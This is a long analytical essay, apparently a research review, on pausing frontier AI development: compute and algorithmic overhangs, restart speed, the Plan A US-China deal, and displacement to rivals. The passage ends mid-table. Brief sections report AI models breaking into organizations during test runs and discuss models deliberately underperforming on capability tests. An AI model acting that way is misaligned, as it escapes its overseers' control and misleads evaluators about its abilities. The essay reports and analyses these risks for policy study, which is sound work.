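**Limits on chip production.** Governments could stop the stock of AI chips from growing by capping their production or sale. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute and that Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest, so governments would have to regulate only a few designers. Cloud companies have taken between a few weeks and three months to install chips after delivery, but for a new building Epoch AI allows about five months between finishing the roof and starting operations. If sales stopped completely, the stock would stop growing within about half a year, but it would not shrink.

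Stein-Perlman notes that a policy of making compute more expensive clearly does not create an overhang in the way a cap on training can. Compared with a halt to training alone, a limit on chip production leaves less unused compute at the end of a pause, but it also makes the pause harder to undo. A company that abandoned a data center at the planning stage would need about two years to build it once the limit ended, and a chip factory that opened five years late could not easily make up the lost production. The limit would also leave fewer chips for hospitals, film studios and everyone else who uses them for work unrelated to frontier models.

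Owners can quickly switch chips to other work, sometimes without moving any equipment. Anthropic, for example, runs its compute as a single pool for all purposes. Companies can even rent chips to rivals. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic the whole Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100 equivalents.

But a company can move its chips back to training just as easily. A chip that serves customers throughout a pause is still part of the overhang if the company can use it for training as soon as the pause ends. Switching chips to training would mean turning customers away, so the first big run would cost the company revenue as well as electricity. The company might start with a smaller run for that reason, or accept the loss if it feared falling behind its rivals.

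Long contracts would make the chips harder to get back. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* reports that OpenAI mostly rents its compute on long-term contracts and keeps the same chips for several years. If a frontier company gave up such contracts during a pause and a drug company or a bank took them over, the frontier company might have to wait years for the chips or pay the new renter to give them up. For this to absorb much of the overhang, demand from other users would have to grow very fast. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. At that rate, customers would need to use agents 4.6 times as much each year to keep the same proportion of that capacity busy.

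**Aging.** AI chips wear out on their own, but they generally last several years, and people dispute the exact figure. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not subtract retired chips from its totals, because the stock has grown so fast that chips from the last two years make up a large majority of it.

A stock of young chips would shrink very little at first. Suppose every chip lasts exactly five years, and sales grew 2.5-fold each year before the pause, then stopped completely. About 84% of the computing power would be in chips less than two years old when the pause began, and all of these would still work three years later. After four years 60% of the original computing power would remain, and after five years none. Real chips would fail at different ages, and owners who could not buy replacements would probably keep old ones running for longer. Any new sales would also offset the losses. Aging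 could therefore remove most of an overhang if the pause lasted five years or more and the chip industry nearly shut down, but it would remove almost none of it in a pause of one or two years.

A government can also leave the chips where they are and limit how much compute companies may use in a single training run after the pause. Stein-Perlman suggests raising this limit in steps instead of removing it all at once. The limit could take effect the day the pause ended, but a government could remove it just as quickly. It would work only while inspectors could detect runs that exceeded it, and regulators would have to adjust it as training methods improved.

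## Algorithmic overhang: research that continues while training stops

A fixed limit on compute becomes less effective over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less. They call this algorithmic progress, and they count gains from better training data as well as better algorithms. An early study, Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), found that matching the image-recognition system AlexNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. If researchers find more efficient methods during a pause but nobody may use them in a frontier training run, the unused methods form an algorithmic overhang.

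Besides making training cheaper, engineers make finished models cheaper to run, and programmers build better tools around them, such as software that lets a model search the web or test its own code. Similar estimates can measure different gains. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of about 3 to 4 times a year and points out that two concern training and the third concerns running models.

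During a halt to training, new training methods would go unused, but a company could still adopt better tools or cheaper ways of running its models, so existing models would keep getting more useful. These gains can be large. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists an estimate that a single improvement made after pretraining usually helps as much as increasing training compute 5 to 30 times.

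### How fast training gets cheaper

The best-known estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), is that the pretraining compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold each year between 2012 and 2023.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, later put 179 models on a single scale of capability. Their central estimate of algorithmic progress was sixfold a year. To separate better methods from bigger training runs, they estimated how much a model gains from compute alone, using three families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. The families gave very different answers, so the yearly factor could be anywhere from 1 (no progress) to 50.

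*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by a researcher at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives higher figures. For each level of capability, the researcher tracked the least compute any model had used to reach it, and measured how quickly that record fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline was 16-fold per year, and an average that gave more weight to the better-documented levels was about 60-fold. But the results for individual levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. A commenter on the post called the method unreliable because of this range, but agreed that 3-fold was too low.

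The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The threefold figure leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. MIRI's figures describe catching up with a level someone has already reached, which is easier than going beyond it because developers can train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Epoch AI review, whose author also worked on the 2024 paper, now gives a guess of 10 times a year for all training, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50.

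During a pause, the catch-up rate matters mainly for enforcement, because it determines how soon people could build today's frontier models with far fewer chips. Progress at the frontier determines how much more a company could do with its first training run after the pause. If methods improved threefold a year, three years of progress would be worth 27 times as much compute (3 × 3 × 3), multiplied by any growth in compute itself. The table combines the two for a three-year pause. Compute would grow threefold if chip sales stayed at their 2025 level, and 15 to 35 times if the pause did not affect investment.

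| Compute in the first run | Methods stand still | Methods improve 3 times a year | Methods improve 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before the pause | 1 | 27 | 216 |
| 3 times as much | 3 | 81 | 648 |
| 15 times as much | 15 | 405 | 3,240 |
| 35 times as much | 35 | 945 | 7,560 |

### Whether research would keep its pace

The last two columns assume that research continues at its usual speed while frontier training stops. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small language models with and without specific improvements, and compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with the earlier LSTM networks. At a small scale, all the improvements they tested made training only 7.9 times as efficient. When they added published estimates for improvements they had not tested,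 the total gain was still less than 100-fold, compared with the 2024 paper's estimate of about 22,000-fold.

Scale seems to explain most of the difference. The transformer's advantage grew as the researchers used more compute, and when they extended the trend to the large models of 2023, the total gain was about 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data together accounted for a factor of about 1,300, and everything else for a factor of only about 2.6.

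If that is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a stream of discoveries came from a few, whose benefits grew as companies bought more chips. The table would then count some progress twice, because a company that trains a transformer with 15 times as much compute already gets the benefit of scale. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger transformers that all include one fixed improvement. The models' efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but does not rise relative to ordinary transformers.

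Methods that work only at scale are hard to recognize in small experiments, and some methods that do well in small experiments fail at scale. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, on innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Some of the methods researchers collected during a pause would therefore fail in a large training run.

The evidence for scale is an extrapolation from small experiments to training runs at least 10,000 times as large. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which it thinks better data explains more easily. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most measured progress has come from data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, by Patel and Han, compares model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Its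 results appear to support the same conclusion, though Patel and Han call that reading naive. Researchers could continue to work on data during many kinds of pause.

Researchers have also made important discoveries with very few chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and finds that a limit of eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of them. The transformer's inventors used a single machine with eight older chips, though the design's largest benefits appeared only later, at scale.

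Peter Barnett counted only the experiments in the papers that introduced each method, so he missed failed attempts and most later tests at larger scale. The compute used to develop new methods has also more than doubled each year. If that continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will need the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s, and a tight limit on compute would stop more research than it would have in the past.

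Companies short of experimental compute could hire more researchers to design better experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well this works. Using 27 yearly records from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, they looked at how each company's mix of chips and staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. From this they estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. If it is above 1, researchers can largely replace compute. If it is 0, a company needs the two in fixed proportions, so extra researchers achieve nothing without extra compute.

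Whitfill and Wu's first estimate was 2.58, which suggests that researchers can easily substitute for compute. But larger frontier models may require larger experiments. When they allowed for this by counting how many near-frontier experiments each company could run, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu lacked data on research compute, so they extrapolated from one report about OpenAI in 2024, assuming that every company had always used a third as much compute for research as for training. They admit that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. The assumption is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's finding that experiments used most of OpenAI's research compute that year.

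The pace of research would depend largely on the rules of the pause. A pause that stopped only large training runs would free some chips for experiments, and the experiments would not have to grow because frontier models would have stopped growing. Research on methods might then speed up. The AI Futures Project's simplest draft would also stop experiments, so American companies would have to rely on theory and on results from elsewhere.

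### AI systems that do research

Existing models could also do some of the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) modeled the loop in which better AI speeds up the research that makes AI better. In their model, progress can keep accelerating without more staff or chips if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests, raises research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate of the actual figure since coding agents appeared is 9%, and they think it has been rising.

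A halt to training would break this loop, because a better training method cannot produce a better AI researcher until someone uses it to train one. But companies could still find ways to run existing models more cheaply, and so run more copies of them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the effect of greater efficiency, which provides more AI research per chip, from that of greater capability, which reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. In the paper's model, research needs every kind of task, so automating some leaves the rest as a bottleneck.

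During a pause, AI systems might speed up research for a while, until the tasks they could not do became the bottleneck. Better tools could ease that bottleneck somewhat. When training resumed, companies could use the methods accumulated during the pause to build AI systems that are better at research, and those systems would speed up research again.

### Why nobody can undo a discovery

An algorithmic overhang is harder to remove than a hardware overhang because a published method stays known, while chips can be switched off and eventually wear out.

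Researchers would have published many of the same methods without a pause, perhaps sooner. But the pause adds a gap between the methods people know and the models they have built. Companies could close that gap after the pause by adopting the methods gradually, if they chose to or regulators required it.

The more lasting problem is that restrictions must cover smaller and smaller training runs as training methods become more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues report that better methods cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that inspectors must either monitor more and more compute over time or monitor a great deal of it from the start.

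Suppose, as an invented example, that training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips for three months, and that inspectors can reliably find only groups of at least 1,000 chips. The table shows how many chips it would take to train the same model later if chips did not improve.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Chips needed after one year | Chips needed after three years | Time until 1,000 chips are enough |
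|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 33,000 | 3,700 | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 17,000 | 460 | 2.6 years |
| 16 times | 6,300 | 24 | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | 1,700 | 1 | 1.1 years |

The last two rows are probably too pessimistic for a three-year pause. MIRI's figures come from about two years of data, in a period when developers were free to experiment and could often learn from stronger models. But better chips would shorten all the times.

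A regulator with the right powers could lower the legal threshold in a day. But each reduction would extend the rules to more owners, including universities and ordinary businesses, and inspectors would have to find much smaller sites. Once the necessary chips fit in a site that inspectors cannot find, lowering the threshold further would achieve little. Advocates of a decades-long pause therefore have to explain how they would enforce it after training becomes cheap, while a six-month pause would mostly avoid the problem.

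### Slowing discovery

Supporters of a pause can reply that governments could slow the discovery of new methods as well as their use. Gundlach and colleagues think limits on compute may slow algorithmic progress substantially. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by University of Chicago researchers who found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Peter Barnett expects compute limits alone to be less effective and would combine them with other legal measures. These limits would also restrict safety experiments, unless officials could tell them apart from capabilities research.

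Slower discovery may backfire later. In *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, a pause in work on efficiency leaves more easy improvements for advanced AI systems to find, so capabilities eventually rise faster. Some of the model's numbers are arbitrary, so it shows only that this could happen.

Companies could also keep their methods secret, so rivals couldn't use them until they rediscovered or stole them. Training would stay expensive for everyone else, but the company that made the discovery could still use it as soon as the pause ended. Secrecy would also conflict with AI Futures Project's proposal that companies publish their safety research, because a technique that makes models safer may also make them more capable. If a company kept a method secret for two years, regulators could wait two years longer before lowering their threshold in response.

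## How fast development would restart, and whether a fast restart is more dangerous

Better chips and unused methods would let companies move quickly once a pause ended. Critics also claim that this speed would do more harm than the pause had done good, but that claim needs separate evidence. Companies could develop AI quickly after a pause and still be safer than if they had never stopped, for instance if researchers had used the pause to learn how to control the next models.

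### Three kinds of restart

Imagine a scale on which the best AI systems gain one point a month. They stand at 100 when a one-year pause begins, so without the pause they would reach 124 two years later. The table shows where they might be at that point with the pause, one year after it ends.

| Kind of restart | Score | Points gained per month since the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Resumes the old rate | 112 | 1 |
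| Catches up with the old trend | 124 | 2 |
| Jumps past the old trend | 130 | 2.5 |

If development resumes at its old rate after a one-year pause, each advance arrives a year late. If it catches up with the original trend by the end of the second year, the delay is gone, and people have had 12 months instead of 24 to adjust to 24 points of progress. If it overtakes that trend, dangerous systems arrive sooner than they would have without a pause.

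Chips left unused during a pause could help developers catch up to the trend AI would have followed without the pause, but not exceed it, because a company that pauses ends up with no more chips than if nobody had paused. Exceeding the trend would require something else, such as governments abandoning the pause to race each other and spending far more than before.

### What happened with other technologies

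In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for other technologies that had stalled and then caught up with their old trend, and found no clear case. Land speed records came closest, but they caught up only temporarily, and few people work on very fast cars.

The best candidate anyone has suggested to Heninger for fast growth after a pause is the US Navy between the world wars. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty stopped most battleship construction until the mid-1930s. One set of figures has the US Navy's total tonnage growing nearly sixfold between 1940 and 1945, but Heninger does not trust these figures, which count supply ships along with warships and seem to be wrong by a factor of ten in places. No other great power clearly shows the same pattern, except perhaps Italy, and the war explains the American shipbuilding better than the treaty does. But the case shows that a restart can take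 a new direction. Engineers had kept improving aircraft while few battleships were being built, so the wartime navy put much of its effort into aircraft carriers.

Heninger's survey is reassuring only if AI resembles the technologies in it. Frontier AI depends unusually heavily on chips, and the stock of chips can keep growing during a pause because people buy them for other reasons. Companies can also use those chips to run AI systems that do research. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* examines what happens if investment grows three times as fast in the years before AI takes over most intellectual work. The peak speed of progress afterwards rises by about a tenth if the extra chips only train larger models, but roughly doubles if they also run more AI researchers. These numbers are illustrative, but racing cars and battleships could not design their own successors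 at all. AI research after past AI winters may be a closer comparison.

One example of a deliberate pause is the halt in nuclear testing that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began in November 1958 while they negotiated a ban. Their laboratories kept designing weapons they could not test. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb the next day.

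| | Tests in 1958 | Tests in 1959 and 1960 | Tests in 1961 | Tests in 1962 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 34 | 0 | 59 | 79 |
| United States | 77 | 0 | 10 | 96 |

The Soviet Union carried out 138 tests in 1961 and 1962, almost exactly as many as it would have in four years at its 1958 rate, so by that measure it caught up completely. But 1958 was an unusually busy year because both countries hurried to finish tests before the moratorium began. Four years at the 1957 rate of 16 tests a year would have produced only 64, less than half the number the Soviet Union carried out in 1961 and 1962. One of the 1961 bombs had a yield of about 50 megatons, more than three times that of the largest American test.

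The United States caught up much less, with 106 tests in the two years against the 308 that its 1958 rate would have produced. The Soviet Union had prepared its tests in secret. The Americans resumed underground tests within about two weeks but atmospheric ones only in April 1962. Both countries had weapons designs waiting, so the difference in preparation probably explains much of the difference in speed. However, the number of tests measures effort rather than progress, and a government can order more tests much more easily than a company can make a model more capable.

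### When speed makes a restart more dangerous

Gan models one laboratory from the point where AI takes over its coding. To separate the effect of speed from the benefits of safety research, Gan assumes that safety research achieves nothing. A pause then cannot make later models safer, so it changes the risk only by changing how long the laboratory spends with each model.

The laboratory's compute doubles every six months, so it has four times as much after a 12-month pause. In the model, research speed grows with the square root of compute, so the laboratory restarts at twice its old speed. Its advantage then shrinks, because a laboratory that never paused would also have gained compute by the time it reached each later milestone. At the last milestone, the restarted laboratory is about 35% faster than it would have been there without the pause. Gan's formula implies that it completes the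 whole period in 11 months of work instead of 18, so the 12-month pause delays it by about five months.

To find the effect on risk, Gan adds up the hazard from every month to get the cumulative hazard, *H*. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), so the model's 75% risk without a pause corresponds to an *H* of 1.386, half from state hazard and half from step hazard.

| | No pause | 12-month pause at the start |
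|---|---|---|
| State hazard while waiting | 0 | 0.028 |
| State hazard during development | 0.693 | 0.492 |
| Step hazard | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Total | 1.386 | 1.213 |
| Chance of catastrophe | 75% | 70.3% |

The fast restart makes the pause safer. The laboratory waits while its model is fairly harmless, which adds 0.028, and then moves quickly through the dangerous models, which subtracts 0.201. The chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points even though nobody has learned anything.

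A later pause keeps the laboratory running a more dangerous model, while the saving from the faster restart hardly changes, so a pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk. If every model were equally dangerous to keep running, a pause at any date would raise the risk, because the laboratory would still take longer to finish.

All this depends on the assumption that step hazard, the monthly danger from advancing, is proportional to speed. When the laboratory advances twice as fast, the monthly danger doubles but the step takes half as many months, so its total danger stays the same. Gan acknowledges, citing Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2026), that a fast restart could add risk if the monthly danger rose more than proportionally with speed.

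Suppose instead that the monthly danger rose with the square of speed. Doubling the speed would then make an advance four times as dangerous per month and twice as dangerous overall. With Gan's other figures unchanged, step hazard after the pause would rise from 0.693 to about 0.98, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 78%, three percentage points higher than without a pause. The early pause would leave the chance of catastrophe unchanged if doubling the speed roughly tripled the monthly danger from advancing.

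One reason to expect danger to rise that steeply is that some faults take time to appear. If a fault shows up after two months of use, developers who release a model every four months can fix it before building the next one, while developers who release one every month will have built two more models on top of it. Another reason is that legislatures and hospitals don't work faster when AI companies do. But AI systems could do much of the testing, and more compute would speed that up too. Nobody has measured how the danger changes with speed, so the model can't show whether a fast restart is worse.

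A fast restart matters less if safety research works during the pause. In Gan's main scenario, a year's pause that moves compute into safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 20%, even with a fast restart. The extra speed would have to multiply all the remaining danger by about six to cancel that benefit. A fast restart is therefore most worrying after pauses in which researchers learn little or an enormous amount of compute builds up.

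### A much larger build-up

AI Futures Project's main proposal would deliberately allow such a build-up. *AI 2040: Plan A* describes a deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July. The plan includes some pauses, but Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the group, told Lawfare that it is mostly a "graduated controlled scale-up". The two countries would hold back new training methods and make AI more capable mainly by adding chips. This would give them more control over progress, because inspectors can guard chips but cannot stop people from copying a method.

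Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that if the deal collapsed, the two countries might race through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve very quickly. The countries would have far more compute than if they had raced in 2030, since compute would grow about a hundredfold from 2030 to 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040.

How much faster the race would be depends on how much research speeds up with more chips. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times the compute makes research about three times as fast, while Forethought attributes to his group an estimate of about five times. The table shows how long an intelligence explosion would last if it would have taken a year with 2030 levels of compute.

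| When the deal collapses | Compute compared with 2030 | Duration if tenfold compute means 3 times the speed | Duration if it means 5 times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 6 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 4 or 5 days | 14 hours |

On either guess, people would have very little time to notice and correct a mistake. How much this worsens the outcome depends on how dangerous the race would have been without the deal. Forethought points out that if an intelligence explosion in 2030 were already 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one could hardly be worse. If the risk were only 10%, because a shortage of chips would have prevented any explosion, the extra compute could create a new danger. People who are relatively optimistic about AI therefore have more reason to fear a fast restart than those who already expect a catastrophe.

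*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the plan's co-authors, cites an estimate of about 50% that the kind of deal the plan proposes would break down or seriously degrade within ten years. The post accepts that a poorly run slowdown can leave people worse off than none. It still gives a crude ten-year slowdown a 50% chance of leading to a great future, compared with 20% for no slowdown and 95% for a well-executed Plan A. These figures are personal guesses.

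### Ways to make a restart gradual

Regulators could raise the limit on training runs in steps, as Stein-Perlman suggests. If compute had grown 16-fold during the pause, for example, a limit that doubled every six months would spread the increase over two years. But it would not delay the use of better methods that researchers had found during the pause.

Gan suggests limiting the share of compute that goes into capability research. After a one-year pause, a laboratory with four times as much compute needs only an eighth of it, instead of half, to repeat the path it would have followed. Every milestone then arrives exactly a year late. If safety research achieves nothing, this slow restart leaves a 75.7% chance of catastrophe, which is worse than the 70.3% for the fast one, because the laboratory spends longer with dangerous models. (If danger rises with the square of speed, the slow restart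 is about two points better.)

The main advantage of the slow restart is the compute it frees. In one of Gan's versions, the laboratory puts everything into safety research for a year, then repeats its old path with an eighth of its compute and gives the rest to safety. The chance of catastrophe falls to 2% if safety research is as productive as he assumes. Customers would get nothing for 30 months, which few companies could survive. A milder version has a learning period of 7.5 months, after which the laboratory gives 39% of its compute to customers. The risk of catastrophe is then 8%, and customers lose about 4% of the value they would have received over five years, including about half of the value they would have received in the first two.

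Regulators could also require a laboratory to pass a safety test at each level of capability before advancing. AI Futures Project would work toward this in stages. A government would first replace a full halt with one of the group's milder rules, either the minimum shares of compute or the limit on which models may help with AI research. It would raise the safety share only if companies seemed to be producing useful safety work. Outside testers would measure the companies' internal models so that officials could tighten the rules if capabilities rose too quickly. Later, several independent assessors would estimate each company's risk so that the government could enforce a monthly cap.

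Companies would have a reason to make their models do badly on the capability tests, although testers could look for this by training the models further on the same tasks. AI Futures Project also worries that companies would put pressure on the assessors and that a government could use their judgments to punish companies it disliked. A pause that ends only when tests are passed also has no fixed end date. In Gan's model, a monthly risk limit delays development by 12 months under his main assumptions, by 25 months if safety research is half as productive, and by 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A restart that depends on passing tests may be safer than a scheduled one, but it may also come much later than promised.

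### Destroying the chips

These rules work only if someone can still enforce them. If the United States and China fell out over Taiwan and stopped admitting each other's inspectors, nobody could hold either country to a gradual restart. Plan A therefore includes a threat it calls mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. Each country would also have switches that could disable the other's chips. If the deal collapsed, the new chips would be destroyed and both countries would return to protected reserves roughly in proportion to what they owned before the deal.

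Kokotajlo describes this as a fail-safe that makes the plan less risky. He thinks a limited version might happen anyway, because frightened governments could fire missiles at each other's data centers. He would rather give them a way to destroy the chips that is less likely to start a world war.

Forethought doubts that the threat would work. A country that cheated might finish an intelligence explosion before its rival noticed, or copy its new models to a safe place before losing its data centers. The rival would have to carry out the threat knowing that it would probably lose its own data centers in return. The fear of retaliation that discourages nuclear attacks could therefore discourage a country from enforcing the deal. By the late 2030s, the rival would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which might make up most of the economy. Forethought suggests letting very reliable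 AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval, but people would then have to trust AI with the kind of decision the deal is meant to keep under control.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Canada and Mongolia have their own interests and might not agree to host targets. He adds that making data centers vulnerable does not necessarily make the situation stable. Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that the plan details the inspections and the threat but not how the two countries would make decisions together. That omission matters for the restart because disputes about what to allow next could cause the collapse.

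Even if the threat worked, it would restore only part of the earlier situation. Plan A requires companies to publish their algorithms, and a joint body would decide which were too dangerous to use. Both countries would therefore restart with roughly 2030 levels of compute but with the methods known when the deal collapsed, including those the body had banned.

Forethought leans toward the opposite arrangement, in which governments stop building data centers and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better methods. Those methods could leak to secret projects, and they might produce systems whose reasoning people cannot read. But Forethought argues that this would be easier to reverse. Governments that needed more compute could build it, though that would take time, while governments that had built too much would have to persuade its owners to give it up.

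## Whether a pause shifts development to less cautious developers

Governments can plan a gradual restart for the companies they regulate, but they have much less control over developers elsewhere. In September Amodei wrote that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". The second concern is displacement, in which development moves from those who pause to those who do not.

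The argument that displacement makes a pause irreversible depends on four claims: other developers carry on, they catch up, they are less careful than the developer that paused, and that developer cannot regain its position. If each claim had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be about 41%.

### How far behind the rivals are

A developer's lead is the number of months since it was at its rival's current level. Amodei thinks leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but he puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months, according to Mathur. AI Futures Project estimates the US-China gap at four to eight months, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates it at six or seven.

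Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are also close behind. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. That estimate is old, and many of the strongest open models now come from Chinese companies, so today's gap may be closer to the gap for Chinese models.

These estimates compare finished models, but a country can be close behind in models while far behind in the resources needed to build them. Anthropic says in a paper on competition with China that democracies have a substantial lead in compute but that Chinese laboratories are not far behind in model quality. One explanation is that laboratories that are behind learn from the leader.

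### Catching up with a developer that has stopped

ChinaTalk compares Chinese companies to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. The companies can train on the outputs of American models, adopt efficiency gains that American companies have already proved, and buy the same training environments for less. They also read researchers' blog posts, and spies can steal secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help, China would be 13 or 14 months behind instead of six or seven.

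A follower that relies on copying the leader slows down when the leader stops. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader is 60 points ahead on a capability scale and both sides gain 10 points a month, which makes the lead six months. The follower gets two of its 10 points from its own research and eight from copying, and the amount it can copy falls in proportion as the gap narrows. If the leader stops, the follower gains 10 points a month at first, six once the gap has halved, and two by the end. It closes 41 of the 60 points in the first six months and needs another six months to close the rest.

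Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives the general formula. If the follower's own research adds *a* a month, and copying closes a share *δ* of the gap *G* each month, the months it needs to catch up are

ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ*

In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to reach a leader that has halted. Gan took the 12 months from AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year, so the example does not independently support that estimate. Working backwards from the 12 months, he calculated that 81% of the follower's initial progress must come from copying. He then varied that share while keeping the six-month lead.

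| Share of the follower's initial progress that comes from copying | Leader's compute that would match the follower's own research | Months to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 1.7% | 12.0 |
| 61% | 7% | 9.1 |
| 41% | 18% | 7.6 |
| None | 50% | 6.0 |
| None | 100% | 4.4 |

The follower in the last row catches up in less than six months because compute has kept growing, so the follower has more chips than the leader had at the same stage.

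The first row may overstate the leader's advantage, because 1.7% is very little for a country with several strong AI companies. mtslive's *America First* doubts that laboratories dependent on American models could take the lead if those models stopped improving. But it notes that Chinese laboratories pioneered techniques that American ones now use, and that the evidence for how much they copy consists mainly of "a few interesting tweets". If Chinese companies get only half their progress from copying, the estimate of a year is too long.

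Two American companies with similar amounts of compute are closer to the bottom of the table. By Gan's formula for that case, a company three months ahead of a rival with equal compute could pause for only about two and a half months before the rival caught up.

A leader that slows down keeps more of its lead than one that stops. In the invented example, when the leader halves its speed to five points a month, its 60-point lead shrinks to about 22 points and stays there. In Gan's main example, the leader can cut capability research from 50% of its compute to just under 1% without the follower ever passing it, though by the end the leader has no time left to react to a surprise.

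ChinaTalk reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It expects limits on American companies' compute, or on their use of AI for research, to eliminate a sizeable part of their lead but probably not all of it. Each further advance takes a multiple of the previous compute, so a company that gives up a large share of its chips loses a smaller share of its speed. In Gan's model, a laboratory with a quarter of the compute still works half as fast. If American companies kept developing models but released each one six months later, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, and the true gap might not shrink at all.

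### Secret programs and open models

A secret program would have much less compute than a frontier company, because large data centers are hard to hide. Carlsmith calculates that if better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months, a program with a tenth of the leader's compute would take a little over two years to catch up with a paused leader, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. Epoch AI's researchers later estimated that the compute needed falls faster, by a factor of six each year, which would shorten these times to about 15 and 31 months.

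These times assume that research continues at the same pace during the pause. Carlsmith thinks a government that seriously tried could largely stop secret development within its own borders. A country would find it much harder to be sure that a rival's government has no hidden program, military or otherwise. He says an inspection system good enough to rule that out would itself be frightening. But he thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident for at least a few years that nobody was building the most dangerous systems. For a pause of several months, secret programs with little compute are therefore a small part of the problem, unless they steal a finished model.

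Whether developers of open models stopped would presumably depend on the laws of their own countries. Their releases, unlike those of closed developers, can be impossible to reverse, because once a company publishes a model's weights, other people can keep copies, remove its safeguards and train it further. If a pause lets open developers reach a level that only closed companies had reached before, ending the pause would not limit that ability to a few companies again. But open models would probably have reached that level some months later anyway, so losing those months matters only if closed companies would have used them to prepare defenses.

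### Whether the rivals are less careful

The events of 2026 make it hard to sort American companies into careful and careless ones. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Both companies that announced pauses are on the list.

The companies differed in how they disclosed their models' break-ins. After reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic reported that its models had broken into three organizations. Google reported in September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, but only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it. This suggests that Anthropic was more open, though the number of incidents does not show which company was safer, because a company that searches its records more thoroughly will find more.

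TokenFeed cites Anthropic's count that only three of China's 13 top laboratories had published safety evaluations. This is some evidence that Chinese developers are less careful, but it doesn't measure how much less, and a laboratory can test its models without publishing the results. Anthropic used the figure to argue for tighter chip controls, which would also hold back its competitors. Gan simply assumes that the follower's safety knowledge grows half as fast as the leader's normally does.

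A follower's models could be dangerous even if it is as careful as the leader, so the harm from displacement depends on how much worse it is for the follower to arrive first than for the leader to. AI Futures Project argues that American restraint would also slow China, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from. If so, a pause would move some development to China and prevent some altogether.

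### Rules that protect the leader and endanger everyone else

A government could make its own companies safer and still increase the danger to the world. Gan tests this by taking the rules he had tried on a single laboratory and adding a foreign follower. A monthly cap on risk lowers the chance of a catastrophe caused by the leader's models from 75% to 65% if the follower is ignored, but it raises the chance of a catastrophe anywhere from 80% to 97% when the follower is included.

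| Rule for the leader | Chance of catastrophe anywhere | Part caused by the follower |
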